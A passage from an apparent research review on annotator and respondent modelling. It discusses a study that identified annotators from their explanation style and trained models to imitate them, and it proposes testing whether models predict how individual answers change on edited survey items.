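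Annotators have individual habits, but a single annotation shows them only faintly. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. After the researchers removed much of the sentences' influence on the annotations, a classifier identified who had written a single annotation 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it received the average of 50 annotations by the same person, its accuracy rose to 96.4 per cent, because averaging largely cancelled out the content of individual items and left the person's habits.

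Those habits may not reflect how an annotator chooses labels. One annotator wrote longer explanations, and another used more words like "might", so the classifier could identify people from their prose. Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each annotator, partly by teaching them to prefer that annotator's response to an item over another annotator's. In the main version for this task, both responses had the same label, so the extra training mostly concerned the explanation. A model trained this way could imitate an annotator convincingly without learning which features of an item would change the annotator's label.

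### The same people on edited items

None of these studies reports how well a model predicted the change in a person's answer between an original item and its edited version. Lowmanstone and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested their models on unedited, held-out items. In Twin-2K, each person saw the same version twice. In some of the 19 later studies, one person saw several versions, and the data are public, but Peng and colleagues compare individual answers or average effects, not how each person's answer changed between versions.

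The Twin-2K panel would have been well suited to such a test. In the repeat survey, half the people could have seen the other version of each experiment while the rest saw the same one again. The first group would have shown how each person's answers changed after an edit, and the second how much answers change without one. Participants received $6 each for the repeat survey, about $12,000 in total, and switching versions would have cost nothing extra. But one pair of answers per experiment would not have been enough to separate a real change from noise for any one person. That would take dozens of edits of the same feature, with some unedited items repeated among them.
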